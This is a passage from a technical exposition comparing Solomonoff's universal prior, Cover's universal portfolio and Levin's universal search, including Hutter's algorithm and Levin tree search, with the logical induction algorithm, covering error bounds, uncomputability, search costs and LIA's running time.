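The guarantee compares the fund only with portfolios whose proportions never change. Suppose the first horse wins the first 500 races and the second horse wins the next 500. An investor who switches from the first horse to the second after race 500 ends with 1. The best constant portfolio, split half and half, ends with 2^(-1,000), and Cover's fund ends with about 4 × 10^(-303).

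Zhang and colleagues modify Cover's fund to redistribute a little of the managers' money evenly among them each day. Their regret bound grows with the number of switches and only logarithmically with the number of days. They also prove that no method can keep regret logarithmic against portfolios that drift arbitrarily.

The fund could instead include the switching strategies from the start by giving half of its capital to 1,000 managers, one for each day on which an investor might switch from the first horse to the second. Each manager starts with 1/2,000 of the fund's capital, so the fund ends with at least 1/2,000 of what the best of them would have had if it had started with all the money. This works for any list of strategies that can't go into debt, as long as their starting shares add up to 1, so the managers can be arbitrary programs.

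## Solomonoff's mixture over all programs

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction also spreads its starting weight over arbitrary programs. The programs predict the next bit of a sequence such as 010101…, and the theory averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Garrabrant and colleagues follow Solomonoff in combining the advice of many programs, but they replace the predictors with traders. This changes how much a small starting weight matters and which patterns the mixture can learn.

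### Averaging every predictor

A predictor ν gives every finite string x of bits a number ν(x), the probability that the sequence starts with x. Its probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore ν(x1)/ν(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Solomonoff's mixture is

M(x) = the sum, over all predictors ν, of 2^(-K(ν)) × ν(x),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν in a prefix-free language. The weights add up to at most 1. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reads them as prior beliefs, so that the mixture's predictions follow from Bayes' rule.

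Suppose there were only two predictors. One has weight 1/2 and always assigns probability 0.5 to the next bit being 1. The other has weight 1/8 and always assigns it probability 0.9. After ten 1s in a row, the first contributes 1/2 × 0.5^10 = 0.0005 to M(x), and the second contributes 1/8 × 0.9^10 = 0.0436. The second predictor now has 99% of the total weight, and the mixture assigns probability 0.896 to the next bit being 1.

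Some programs stop producing output, so a predictor based on such a program may give x0 and x1 a smaller total probability than x. The difference is the probability that the sequence ends after x. A predictor that may lose probability in this way is a semimeasure. Hutter also describes M(x), up to a constant factor, as the probability that a universal computer prints an output starting with x when coin flips supply its program.

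### From dominance to a limit on errors

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

M(x) ≥ w × ν(x), where w = 2^(-K(ν)).

This line proves dominance, which limits the mixture's errors whenever a computable source μ generates the sequence. Let d be the difference in a given round between the mixture's probability of a 1 and the source's. In 1978, Solomonoff proved a limit on the expected total of d² over all rounds, and Hutter derives it in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

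The derivation measures each round's error by relative entropy, the average of ln(source's probability of the bit / mixture's probability of the bit) when the source generates the bit. Relative entropy is always at least 2d², where d is the difference between the probabilities the source and the mixture give to a 1. For example, if the source gives a 1 probability 0.50 and the mixture gives it 0.40, the relative entropy is 0.0204 and 2d² is 0.02.

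Adding these logarithms over n rounds is the same as multiplying the ratios inside them, and the product of the ratios is μ(x)/M(x), where x is the string of all n bits. By dominance, this is at most 1/w for every string. The expected total of 2d² is therefore at most ln(1/w), which is K(μ) × ln 2, and so

expected total of d² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 34.7, however long the sequence. The mixture's probability is therefore off by 0.1 or more in at most 3,466 rounds on average. *New Error Bounds* also covers predictors that guess each bit at random according to their own probabilities. If such a predictor knows the 100-bit source and makes 10,000 wrong guesses on average, the mixture makes at most about 1,247 more.

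*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies learned predictors that approximate the mixture, still uses total squared error as its main measure. This measure gives no guarantee for any particular round. After n ones in a row, the mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 is about 2^(-K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. Hutter points out that this probability is unusually high at round numbers such as n = 2^20, which have short descriptions.

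The limit also depends on the programming language. Switching to another universal language changes every K by at most a constant, but the constant can be huge. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of language makes the error limits arbitrarily large, much as a bad ordering of the traders does in LIA.

### Predictors as bettors

A predictor can also bet on the sequence at even odds, by splitting its money between 0 and 1 in proportion to its probabilities. If it gives a 1 probability 0.90, it stakes 90% of its money on 1 and 10% on 0. A winning stake doubles, so its money is multiplied by 1.8 if the bit is 1 and by 0.2 if the bit is 0. A predictor that starts with one unit of money and assigns probability ν(x) to the sequence x has 2^n × ν(x) units after the n bits of x.

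The two factors average to 1, so on coin flips the bettor's money stays the same on average. If the predictor loses probability, the money shrinks on average. Capital that is never negative and never grows on average is a supermartingale, and dividing any supermartingale that starts with at most 1 by 2^n gives a semimeasure. So a mixture of all predictors is also a mixture of all bettors. In 1970, Leonid Levin enlarged Solomonoff's class to include every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. The enlarged class corresponds to the supermartingales that can be approximated this way, up to a constant factor in the starting money, and 2^n × M(x) is the capital of a universal bettor.

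Like Cover's fund, the universal bettor always has at least w times as much money as a member with weight w. The table compares the mixture with LIA's combined trader.

| | Solomonoff's mixture | LIA's combined trader |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Predictors, which give a probability for every next bit | Traders, which buy and sell at the day's prices |
| Dominance | M(x) ≥ w × ν(x) | Worth of the sum ≥ w × worth of the member − 2 |
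| What limits a member's losses | Its capital starts positive and never goes below zero | The budget rule |
| What a weight of w costs | At most ln(1/w)/2 in total squared error | Up to a factor of 1/w in profit |

The two entries in the last row come from similar limits. Suppose the mixture sets the prices, and a bettor stakes its money according to the true source μ. The bettor's capital after x is μ(x)/M(x), which is at most 1/w. In LIA, a trader's worth stays below 3/w. For a weight of 2^(-100), both limits are above 10^30.

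But the bettor compounds its gains, so if the mixture's probabilities are always off by 0.1, it should reach its limit within about 3,466 rounds. A trader that gains 0.10 a day on a single share would need about 3.8 × 10^31 days.

### Why no program can compute the mixture

Solomonoff's original mixture covers the computable predictors, but because of the halting problem, no program can list all of these and nothing else. A program can list Levin's larger class, which consists of all semimeasures that programs can approximate from below.

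The mixture is still uncomputable. A program can run more and more of the members for longer and longer and add up their contributions so far. This sum rises towards M(x), but the program can never determine how close the sum is, because a member that has produced nothing yet may still contribute. The estimate of a prediction is the ratio of two such sums, so it can fall as well as rise.

No program can compute the mixture's next-bit probabilities, even to within 0.01. If one could, another program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit with the lower estimated probability. The mixture would give each actual bit a probability of at most 0.51, so its squared error would be at least 0.24 in every round. But the sequence would be computable, and the mixture's total squared error on any computable sequence is finite.

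LIA's list is computable because each trader comes with a time limit. Time limits on the predictors would make their mixture computable too, but the same trick would produce a computable sequence that the mixture never learns. The logical induction criterion permits a similar weakness in LIA against traders with enough time to run it. Solomonoff's error bound covers every computable source, however slow.

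### Averaging two logical inductors

The average of two of Solomonoff's mixtures, perhaps based on different programming languages, is about as good as either. If both give a source the weight w, their average gives every string at least w times the probability the source gives it. Even if only one does, the average keeps half that weight, and the limit on total squared error rises by only 0.35.

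Sam Eisenstat asked whether an average of two logical inductors for the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. Garrabrant's post *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample. Let P be any logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and let χ_n be the sentence that is true exactly when P's price for χ_n on day n is below 0.50. As with the earlier self-referential sentences, P's price for χ_n on day n tends to 0.50.

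Suppose computing this price takes f(n) steps. A second market, P′, uses the same construction as LIA but lets each trader's program run for a time polynomial in f(n) instead of n. Its list still includes all the efficient traders, so P′ is also a logical inductor. Its traders have time to work out whether χ_n is true, so its day-n price for χ_n gets close to 1 when the sentence is true and close to 0 when it is false.

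| Price of χ_n on day n, for large n | χ_n true | χ_n false |
|---|---|---|
| P | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| P′ | about 1 | about 0 |
| Average | about 0.75 | about 0.25 |

Suppose a trader buys one share when the average price is near 0.75 and sells one share when it is near 0.25. It trades again only after the deductive process settles the sentence. After finitely many early mistakes, it gains about 0.25 per trade, so it exploits the average. The trader is efficient because it can infer from the price whether χ_n is true. It can also be continuous, for example by making no trades at prices between 0.40 and 0.60.

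The trader can't do this in either market alone, because P's price is too close to 0.50 to reveal the answer and P′'s price leaves almost nothing to gain. Nobody trades at the average price, so nothing corrects it. If all the traders were in one market, this trader's purchases at 0.75 would push the price towards 1. LIA therefore adds up the traders' orders first and then sets one list of prices at which they all trade.

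The counterexample compares prices on the day that each sentence refers to. Both markets eventually price every χ_n correctly, so their average does too. Eisenstat therefore asks, in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, whether an average of two logical inductors' limiting prices is also the limit of some logical inductor. This can't hold for every weighted average, because there are uncountably many weights but only countably many logical inductors, each of which is a program. That leaves open whether it holds for computable weights.

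### Patterns in part of a sequence

Solomonoff's error limit requires a computable source for the whole sequence. Suppose instead that the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. Classification has the same structure. A program that reads handwritten characters receives an image, then its label, then another image, and a simple rule may determine each label from its image even if the images follow no rule.

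Dominance doesn't guarantee that the mixture learns the even bits. A simple predictor could assign probability 1/2 to each value of every odd bit and probability 1 to the correct value of every even bit. Over 1,000 bits, its total logarithmic loss would be 500 × ln 2, or about 347. If its shortest program has 50 bits, the mixture's total loss is at most about 381. But this limit applies only to the total, so the mixture could predict the even bits badly if it predicted the odd ones better than chance.

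*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that whether the mixture learns a pattern in only some of a sequence's bits depends on how it handles the probability lost to programs that stop. The normalized version divides the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 by their sum, so 0.001 and 0.499 become 0.002 and 0.998. Suppose a program that always finishes either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction, and every prediction it makes on the sequence is correct. The paper proves that if the program makes infinitely many predictions, the normalized mixture's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1.

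The proof considers programs that print the sequence so far and then a 0 where the pattern predicts a 1. Anyone who knows the pattern can see where such a program breaks it and cut off the output there, so each of these programs describes both the sequence so far and the point where it ends. Describing the endpoint takes extra information, and by a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the programs that do so have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print the sequence so far. The wrong bit's normalized probability therefore tends to 0.

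Without normalization, the mixture can fail even on repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues build strings after which nearly all the remaining weight belongs to programs that stop. They start from the empty string and fix a number such as 100. Whenever one of the two possible next bits is found to have weight above 2^(-100), they add the other bit. This must end, because each step removes more than 2^(-100) of the available weight. The two continuations of the final string have total weight at most 2^(-99). The string itself has much larger weight, at least a constant times 2^(-K(100)), because knowing the number 100 is enough to build it.

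Joining such strings and writing every bit twice gives a sequence on which the plain mixture's probability for the even bits does not tend to 1, though it stays above some positive constant. Lattimore and colleagues say the plain mixture can still be used for prediction, since its probabilities for 0 and 1 have the same ratio as the normalized ones.

The paper leaves open how fast the normalized mixture learns, whether it learns patterns that hold only with some probability, and whether the result extends to programs that may run forever instead of declining to predict.

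### Whether a universal prior could replace a logical inductor

The result on selected bits does not prove that Solomonoff's mixture could replace traders. One person argued that it could, because a sequence of bits can record which sentences are provable, and the mixture would learn shortcuts from that record such as "if A is provable and A implies B, then B is provable". They withdrew the argument after a critic pointed out that the result does not prove so much.

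That result covers only patterns that determine the next bit from earlier ones. If two future bits will always be equal, the normalized mixture learns to predict the second after seeing the first, but nobody has proved that it gives them equal probabilities beforehand. Logical inductors do learn relations of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with groups of seven sentences of which exactly three are true, where it is hard to tell which three. If an efficient program can write down the groups, the seven prices in each new group eventually add up to about 3 before any of its sentences is settled.

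The learning of partial patterns also depends on which predictors are in the mixture. Take any normalized predictor Q, and a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones that Q finds less likely. Now average Q equally with a predictor H that knows every odd bit but gives each even bit an even chance. Q loses at least half its weight on each odd bit, and H loses half its weight on each even bit. Whenever an even bit is due, H therefore has at least two thirds of the total weight, and the average gives a 1 a probability of at most

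1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

So the average never learns that the even bits are all 1, even if Q assigns this probability 1. If Q is Solomonoff's normalized mixture, H is uncomputable, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. But the theorem depends on the particular class of predictors, since adding a single predictor can make it fail.

In a market, by contrast, a trader can bet on the even bits and ignore the odd ones, so it loses nothing when someone else predicts the odd bits better. If the price of "the next even bit is 1" stays at 0.67, the trader gains 0.33 on each share it buys. It exploits the market regardless of the other traders, so a logical inductor's prices for the even bits must rise towards 1 (provided each bit becomes known in time).

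One reply is that any good method of reasoning should be at least approximately Bayesian. The example is a problem only for a Bayesian whose mixture gives the true sequence no weight. Defenders of logical induction answer that logic is such a case, because no program on the list can predict all of it, though many can predict parts of it.

Garrabrant and colleagues see another problem with using a universal prior for logic. If one numbers the sentences of arithmetic, lets each bit record whether a sentence is true, and conditions the mixture on more axioms every day, the mixture's prior probability for all the axioms used so far tends to 0. Otherwise, a computer running on coin flips would have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible. Probabilities conditional on ever less likely events may behave badly.

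A logical inductor's limiting prices assign a positive probability to the axioms of any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result about sequences of bits. If the language has extra symbols for the bits of a sequence, and the axioms don't constrain those symbols, then the limiting price of "the sequence starts with x" is at least a positive constant times the mixture's probability M(x), for every x. No positive constant times the limiting price stays below M(x) for every x. Like M, the limiting prices are uncomputable, but LIA can compute the prices for any given day.

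## Levin's universal search and the cost of running all programs

Solomonoff's mixture doesn't account for how long its programs run. A computer that actually runs infinitely many programs has to divide its time among them. It can't run them one after another, because the first may never finish and no general test can detect that. Dovetailing instead runs the programs in short interleaved slices and starts more of them as time passes.

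### Equal and unequal slices

The simplest schedule starts one new program in each round and gives every program that has started one step per round.

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | – | 6 |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | 10 |

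Program k takes its tth step in round k + t − 1, so it gets all the steps it needs even if program 1 loops forever. LIA adds its traders the same way, one per day.

This schedule is slow because each program's share of the time keeps shrinking. If program 3 needs 1,000 steps, it finishes after about half a million steps in total. If it needs 10,000 steps, it finishes after about 50 million, which is a hundred times as long.

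Giving each program a fixed share of the steps avoids this. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215…. Program k gets one step in every 2^k. Program 3 takes its 1,000th step at step 7,996 and its 10,000th at step 79,996, so the delay stays at a factor of about 8. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) credits this schedule to Li and Vitányi.

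### Problems with checkable answers

Fixed shares give a general method for any problem whose answers are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but checking proposed factors takes one multiplication. Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, considers problems where, given x, the task is to find a y with a property that a program can check in polynomial time. Most of the paper is about what computer scientists now call NP-completeness, but near the end Levin states without proof that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal, up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of x.

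Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that Andrei Kolmogorov found the optimal algorithm too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov agreed to support the paper if Levin also included the results on NP-completeness, which Levin thought were of narrow interest.

The search uses a prefix-free programming language and works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length L ≤ i from the beginning, with x as input, for 2^(i-L) steps. A program can output anything, so the search checks each output, and the checking counts toward that program's steps. The search stops at the first output that passes the check. The table shows the steps each program gets in a toy language with only four programs.

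| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 | Steps in the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

Suppose only program 110 solves the problem, and it needs 5 steps, including the check. It first gets that many in phase 6, so the search ends after at most 124 steps.

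### Proof of the bound

If a program of length L solves the problem and its answer passes the check within t steps, the search ends in fewer than 2^(L+2) × t steps.

In a prefix-free language, the sum of 2^(-L) over all programs, where L is a program's length, is at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and phases 1 to i together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i, which is less than 2^(i+1).

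The search ends no later than the first phase i that gives the program t steps. If i is greater than L, the program got fewer than t steps in the previous phase, so 2^(i-1-L) < t. If i equals L, this inequality still holds because t is at least 1. In both cases 2^i < 2^(L+1) × t, so the total is less than 2^(i+1) < 2^(L+2) × t.

In the toy example, the bound is 2^5 × 5 = 160. Rerunning every program from the beginning in each phase adds little computation, because the last phase accounts for about half of the total.

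The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the smallest value of 2^L × t gives the tightest bound. Adding one bit of length raises the bound as much as doubling the running time. A 20-bit program that takes a billion steps and a 40-bit program that takes a thousand give almost the same bound, about 4 × 10^15 steps.

### What "constant" means here

Suppose the solving program takes 1,000 steps and the computer performs a billion steps per second.

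| Length L | Factor 2^(L+2) | Bound on total steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 million | 4.2 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| 100 | 5.1 × 10^30 | 5.1 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^17 years |

A hundred bits is the length of about twelve characters of text, so most useful programs are much longer.

The factor is constant because it depends on the program and not on the input. If a 100-bit program solves every solvable instance of size n in n² steps, Levin's search takes fewer than 2^102 × n² steps, which also grows like n². So if any program solves one of Levin's problems in polynomial time, this search already does too, and nobody has to discover the program first. (If an instance has no solution, the search never stops.)

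The number of possible n-bit answers, 2^n, grows much faster than the bound for Levin's search. The bound only drops below 2^n at n = 116, however, where both numbers are above 6 × 10^34. Trying every answer therefore has the better guarantee on every instance that a computer could finish.

Hutter uses a similar argument to show that dividing time among programs by their place in a list is only a constant factor slower than dividing it by their length. The search in phases is itself a program, so it has a place in the list. If it is at place 50, the schedule 1213121… gives it one step in every 2^50, so the schedule is at most about 2^50 times slower than the search in phases. The proof of the Occam bound used the same trick, with one trader that runs many others.

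### Searching for proofs instead

Hutter's own algorithm has a factor of only 5, and it doesn't need answers that are easy to check. It starts from a program p* that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, and runs three processes at once:

- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program p computes the same function as p* and never takes more than t_p(x) steps on input x, it adds p and t_p to a list.
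- The second gets another 10% and computes the listed time bounds for the current input, with shares that depend on length as in Levin's search. It keeps track of the program with the smallest bound so far.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the current best program for 1 step, then the current best for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

Once the second process has found a program with a bound of t steps, the third process needs a run longer than t. The first such run has at most 2t steps, and all the runs up to that point add up to less than 4t. At 80% of the computer's time, this takes 5t. For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

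5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The large factor hasn't disappeared. It now appears in c, which grows like 2^(length of the proof), and in d, which grows like 2^(length of p and t_p together). For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is above 10^300. The algorithm could pay this cost only once, though, because the proof search doesn't depend on x and can resume where it left off when the next input arrives.

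Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and Strassen's takes a multiple of n^2.81. Levin's search doesn't help, because Hutter knew of no way to check a product faster than computing it. If somebody could prove that a program multiplies the matrices in a multiple of n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would already take at most five times that many steps, plus a constant.

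The result requires that the formal system can prove both that the faster program is correct and that its time bound holds. The bound must also be quick to compute, because d multiplies the time spent computing it. A program's actual running time is always a valid bound, but computing it means running the program, so the huge factor d would then multiply the whole running time. Hutter also assumes that switching between programs adds no overhead.

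Without the requirement of proofs, the result would contradict Manuel Blum's theorem that for some problems, whatever program you choose, there is a much faster one. The formal system also can't prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct, because it would then be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Learning the shares

The proof of Levin's bound works for any shares that add up to at most 1, not only 2^(-L). If the right program's share is P, the search ends in fewer than 4t/P steps. With a share of 1/1,000, that is fewer than 4,000t steps, whatever the program's length. Much of the later work is about learning from earlier problems which programs should get large shares.

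One simple method raises a program's share whenever it solves a problem and lowers the others. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, objects that this can slow the search for the next solution, because the shares may fit the earlier problems too closely. His alternative stores each successful program permanently. For the next task, it spends half the time on programs that begin with the latest successful one, and half on new programs, which can call or copy anything in storage. Suppose the last solution has 60 bits and the next task needs that solution plus 10 more bits. The whole program written from scratch has a share of 2^(-70), while the extension of the last solution has a share of 2^(-11), including the halving. If the old solutions are useless, the split slows the search by only a factor of 2.

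Schmidhuber tested this on 60 tasks. The first 30 were to print k ones followed by k twos, for k up to 30, and the method found a general solution in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The other 30 were the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. The method found a general solution to the puzzle within a few more days. It reused the earlier solution in a program that changed the shares of its own continuations, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. Part of the advantage came from the designers, who chose the order of the tasks and wrote the basic instructions, some specific to the puzzle.

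### Levin tree search

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, apply Levin's idea to puzzles, with sequences of moves in place of programs. A policy, usually a neural network, gives a probability to each possible move in a position. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The search always extends the sequence with the lowest cost, where

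cost = (number of moves + 1) / probability.

The search examines at most c positions before reaching a solution, where c is the lowest cost of any solution. In the tree of sequences examined so far, each sequence at the end of a branch has cost at most c, so the number of positions on its branch is at most c times its probability. The branches cover the whole tree, and the probabilities of their ends add up to at most 1, so the tree has at most c positions.

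For a 30-move solution with four options at each move, a policy that gives every option equal probability has a bound of 31 × 4^30, or about 3.6 × 10^19. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.90, the bound is 731. The search cannot rank nodes by probability alone. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree with one endless branch of probability 1/2, which a search that ignores length follows forever.

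The policy can learn from the solutions the search finds. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a random network and tries each training puzzle with a limited number of steps. The network trains on the solutions found, and the limit goes up if a pass through the puzzles solves no new ones. Improving the policy is the main way to make the search faster because, for any policy, there are sets of problems on which no algorithm does much better than the bound in the worst case, according to a proof cited in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023).

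The bound is still poor for long solutions, because the probabilities multiply. If a solution has three stretches and the policy gives each a probability of 1/1,000, the whole solution has a probability of one in a billion. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) introduced a method that in effect starts a new search at every position it reaches and divides its effort among these searches. If the search that starts at the beginning of each stretch gets 1% of the effort, the bound is about 100,000 times the length of a stretch.

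The 2024 method doesn't specify how to divide the search effort. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) favours positions that seem close to the goal and positions in parts of the puzzle that the search has barely explored. The table gives the average number of positions examined on test puzzles. Weighted A* is an older method that uses an estimate of the distance to the goal but doesn't use a policy.

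| Puzzle | Levin tree search | With new searches at each position | Weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collecting diamonds) | 195,451 | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (making objects) | 306,224 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 1,914 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 | 180,381 |

In BoulderDash, plain Levin tree search solved only 10 of the 100 test puzzles, while the new method solved them all. These results reflect training as well as search, because a method that ran out of training time had a policy that had learned little. The new method hardly helps in Sokoban, and Tuero and colleagues suspect this is because Sokoban positions don't fall into clear regions.

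A language model can also supply the probabilities. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, treat each step of a model's reasoning as a move. They tested four models on three kinds of problem. With a fixed number of queries to the model, Levin tree search was about as accurate as the other search methods they tried, or more accurate. But their search stops at the first finished answer without checking it, so the bound covers only the time to reach an answer, which may be wrong.

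A small share matters much less if one counts questions instead of computing time. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) use a language model's probabilities to guess which program a user has in mind, and ask the user for the program's output on well-chosen inputs. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/P, since each answer can rule out many programs. Running a program in Levin's search gives no information about the others, so the search time grows by the full factor of 1/P.

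### Why a market can't stop searching

Levin's search can stop running all other programs once an answer passes the check. LIA has no such stopping point, because no finite record shows that a trader will exploit the market. A trader may stop trading after gaining 1,000, or start winning after a million days of doing nothing. The budget rule permanently bars individual copies of a trader, but copies with larger budgets remain, so LIA has to keep running every trader it has started.

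Proofs would not help LIA much either. *Goedel Machines* notes that universal search does not apply directly to learning by trial and error, where there is no time to test how a behaviour turns out, and suggests proving facts about the behaviour instead. But LIA has no successful trader to find, because it runs the whole list of traders to ensure that no efficient trader exploits its prices.

LIA's weights have to stay fixed from day to day, so it can't learn them while it runs, but someone could use experience with other markets to choose better weights before the first day.

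In both methods, a program with a smaller share can take longer to affect the result. If a program of length L solves the problem, Levin's search can take up to 2^(L+2) times as long as that program, and a trader with a small weight can keep profiting from LIA's prices for a very long time if its stakes stay small. Levin's search divides computing time, so a program with a tiny share gets almost none, whereas LIA's weights divide money, so even a trader with a weight of 10^(-300) can run its program each day up to its time limit.

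## What listing all traders adds to the running time

Each day, LIA runs every active trader's program, applies every budget to every trader, checks the results in all plausible worlds, and searches for prices. Running the programs is the smallest of these four tasks, so it is not the main reason LIA is slow.

### One day's work

Suppose the time limits on the list are n + 1, n² + 2, n³ + 3 and so on. These are enough, because every polynomial lies below one of them. In the diagonal order described earlier, the ten traders active on day 10 use only the first four limits and together take at most 12,360 steps.

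Suppose also that their orders involve ten sentences in total, that C_10 (the number above which all budgets have the same effect) is 1,000, and that the price setter tries prices in steps of 1/1,024.

| Task | Count on day 10 | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Running the programs | at most 12,360 steps | Larger time limits joining the list |
| Applying the budgets | 10,000 budgeted copies | The largest order that any trader can write |
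| Checking worlds | up to 1,024 truth assignments per copy | Each new sentence doubles the number |
| Searching for prices | up to about 2^100 price lists | Each new sentence multiplies the number by about 1,000 |

A search that checks a billion price lists per second could take 40 trillion years. It would take just as long with a single trader that placed the same combined order.

The programs' running time eventually exceeds every polynomial. On day 100, the largest limit on this list is n^14 + 14, or about 10^28 steps. LIA can avoid most of these steps by starting some traders later. If traders with the limit n^j + j start no earlier than day 2^j, the largest limit on day 100 is about 100^6 = 10^12 steps, and the largest on day n is about n^(log₂ n). A slower schedule lowers the total further, but no schedule keeps it below a fixed polynomial forever, because the traders with each limit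 have to start eventually.

### Budgets and worlds

The trader that orders 10^n shares on day n makes C_n exceed 10^n. Strategies can also name intermediate results and reuse them, as Garrabrant and colleagues do when they write out the trader that proves prices converge. A program can start with x₁ = 10 and define each further number as the square of the one before, so that by day 10, ten short lines produce an order for 10^512 shares. LIA would need more than 10^512 copies of this trader with the paper's budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but about 1,700 with the doubling budgets described earlier.

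For each copy, the budget rule goes through the truth assignments for every sentence the trader has ever traded. A trader that orders n² new sentences on day n has traded 385 sentences by the end of day 10, which gives 2^385, or about 8 × 10^115, assignments. LIA also has to find out which assignments are plausible. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete and has no known method that is fast in every case. The cash rule described earlier avoids this check, but it blocks some trades that carry no risk.

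In the 2016 proof, the price setter also goes through every truth assignment, but it doesn't have to. Its condition covers every world, plausible or not, so the order gains most in the world where every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. For ten sentences, the price setter can add up ten numbers instead of checking 1,024 assignments.

### How fine the prices must be

The length of the price search depends on the number of sentences and on how sharply the combined order responds to prices. Let m be the number of sentences and Q the largest number of shares the order trades in any one sentence. Let K measure the sharpness, so that if every price moves by at most δ, every quantity in the order changes by at most Kδ.

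At a fixed point, the order gains nothing in any world. If every price moves by at most δ, the gain on each of the m sentences changes by at most Kδ because of the quantity and Qδ because of the price. The gain can therefore rise to at most

m × (K + Q) × δ.

With steps of 1/1,024, the grid contains a price list whose prices are all within 1/2,048 of those at the fixed point. For ten sentences on day 10, when the limit on the gain is 2^(-10), this is close enough if K + Q is at most 0.2. If K + Q is 2, the steps must be ten times smaller, so there are 10^10 times as many price lists to try.

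An efficient trader can make K very large. For example, it can buy one share at prices up to 0.50 − 10^(-n), sell one at prices from 0.50 + 10^(-n), and change its order linearly between those prices. In that range the order changes by 10^n shares per unit of price, although the numbers that define it have only about n digits.

The budget rule can also make orders change more steeply with price. When trader B wants to sell two shares and has 0.40 left, its order changes by up to 10 shares per unit of price, near a price of 0.80. With only 0.004 left, the rate reaches 1,000, near 0.998. A trader's fixed weight reduces these rates, but they can still keep growing as its remaining budget shrinks.

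Garrabrant and colleagues suggest one variation that would limit how sharply a trader's orders can change with price. Instead of seeing prices, traders could draw random truth values for a sentence, each "true" with probability equal to the sentence's price. A trader would need about a million draws to tell a price of 0.499 from 0.501. If it used N draws to choose an order anywhere from selling one share to buying one, its average order at a price of 0.50 would change with the price at a rate of at most 2√N, or 2,000 for a million draws. An efficient trader has time for only polynomially many draws, so the rate could no longer grow like 10^n. In this version, the market would only have to avoid exploitation with probability 1.

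A simpler way to reduce the running time is to change the daily limits on the combined trader's gain from 2^(-n) to 1/(n(n+1)), which also add up to 1 but shrink far more slowly. On day 100, the limit is then 1/10,100 instead of about 8 × 10^(-31). For ten sentences and the same order, this reduces the number of price lists by a factor of about 10^261.

### Limits on LIA's running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends on how LIA orders its lists. An awkward order could put billions of useless price lists before the first useful one.

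If the traders are listed in an ordinary order, LIA's running time still exceeds 2^(n^c) for every c. The list eventually includes a trader that places orders on n^c new sentences a day, and the budget rule then goes through every truth assignment to those sentences. The list of traders matters most at this step, since each new trader can add more sentences and sharper orders.

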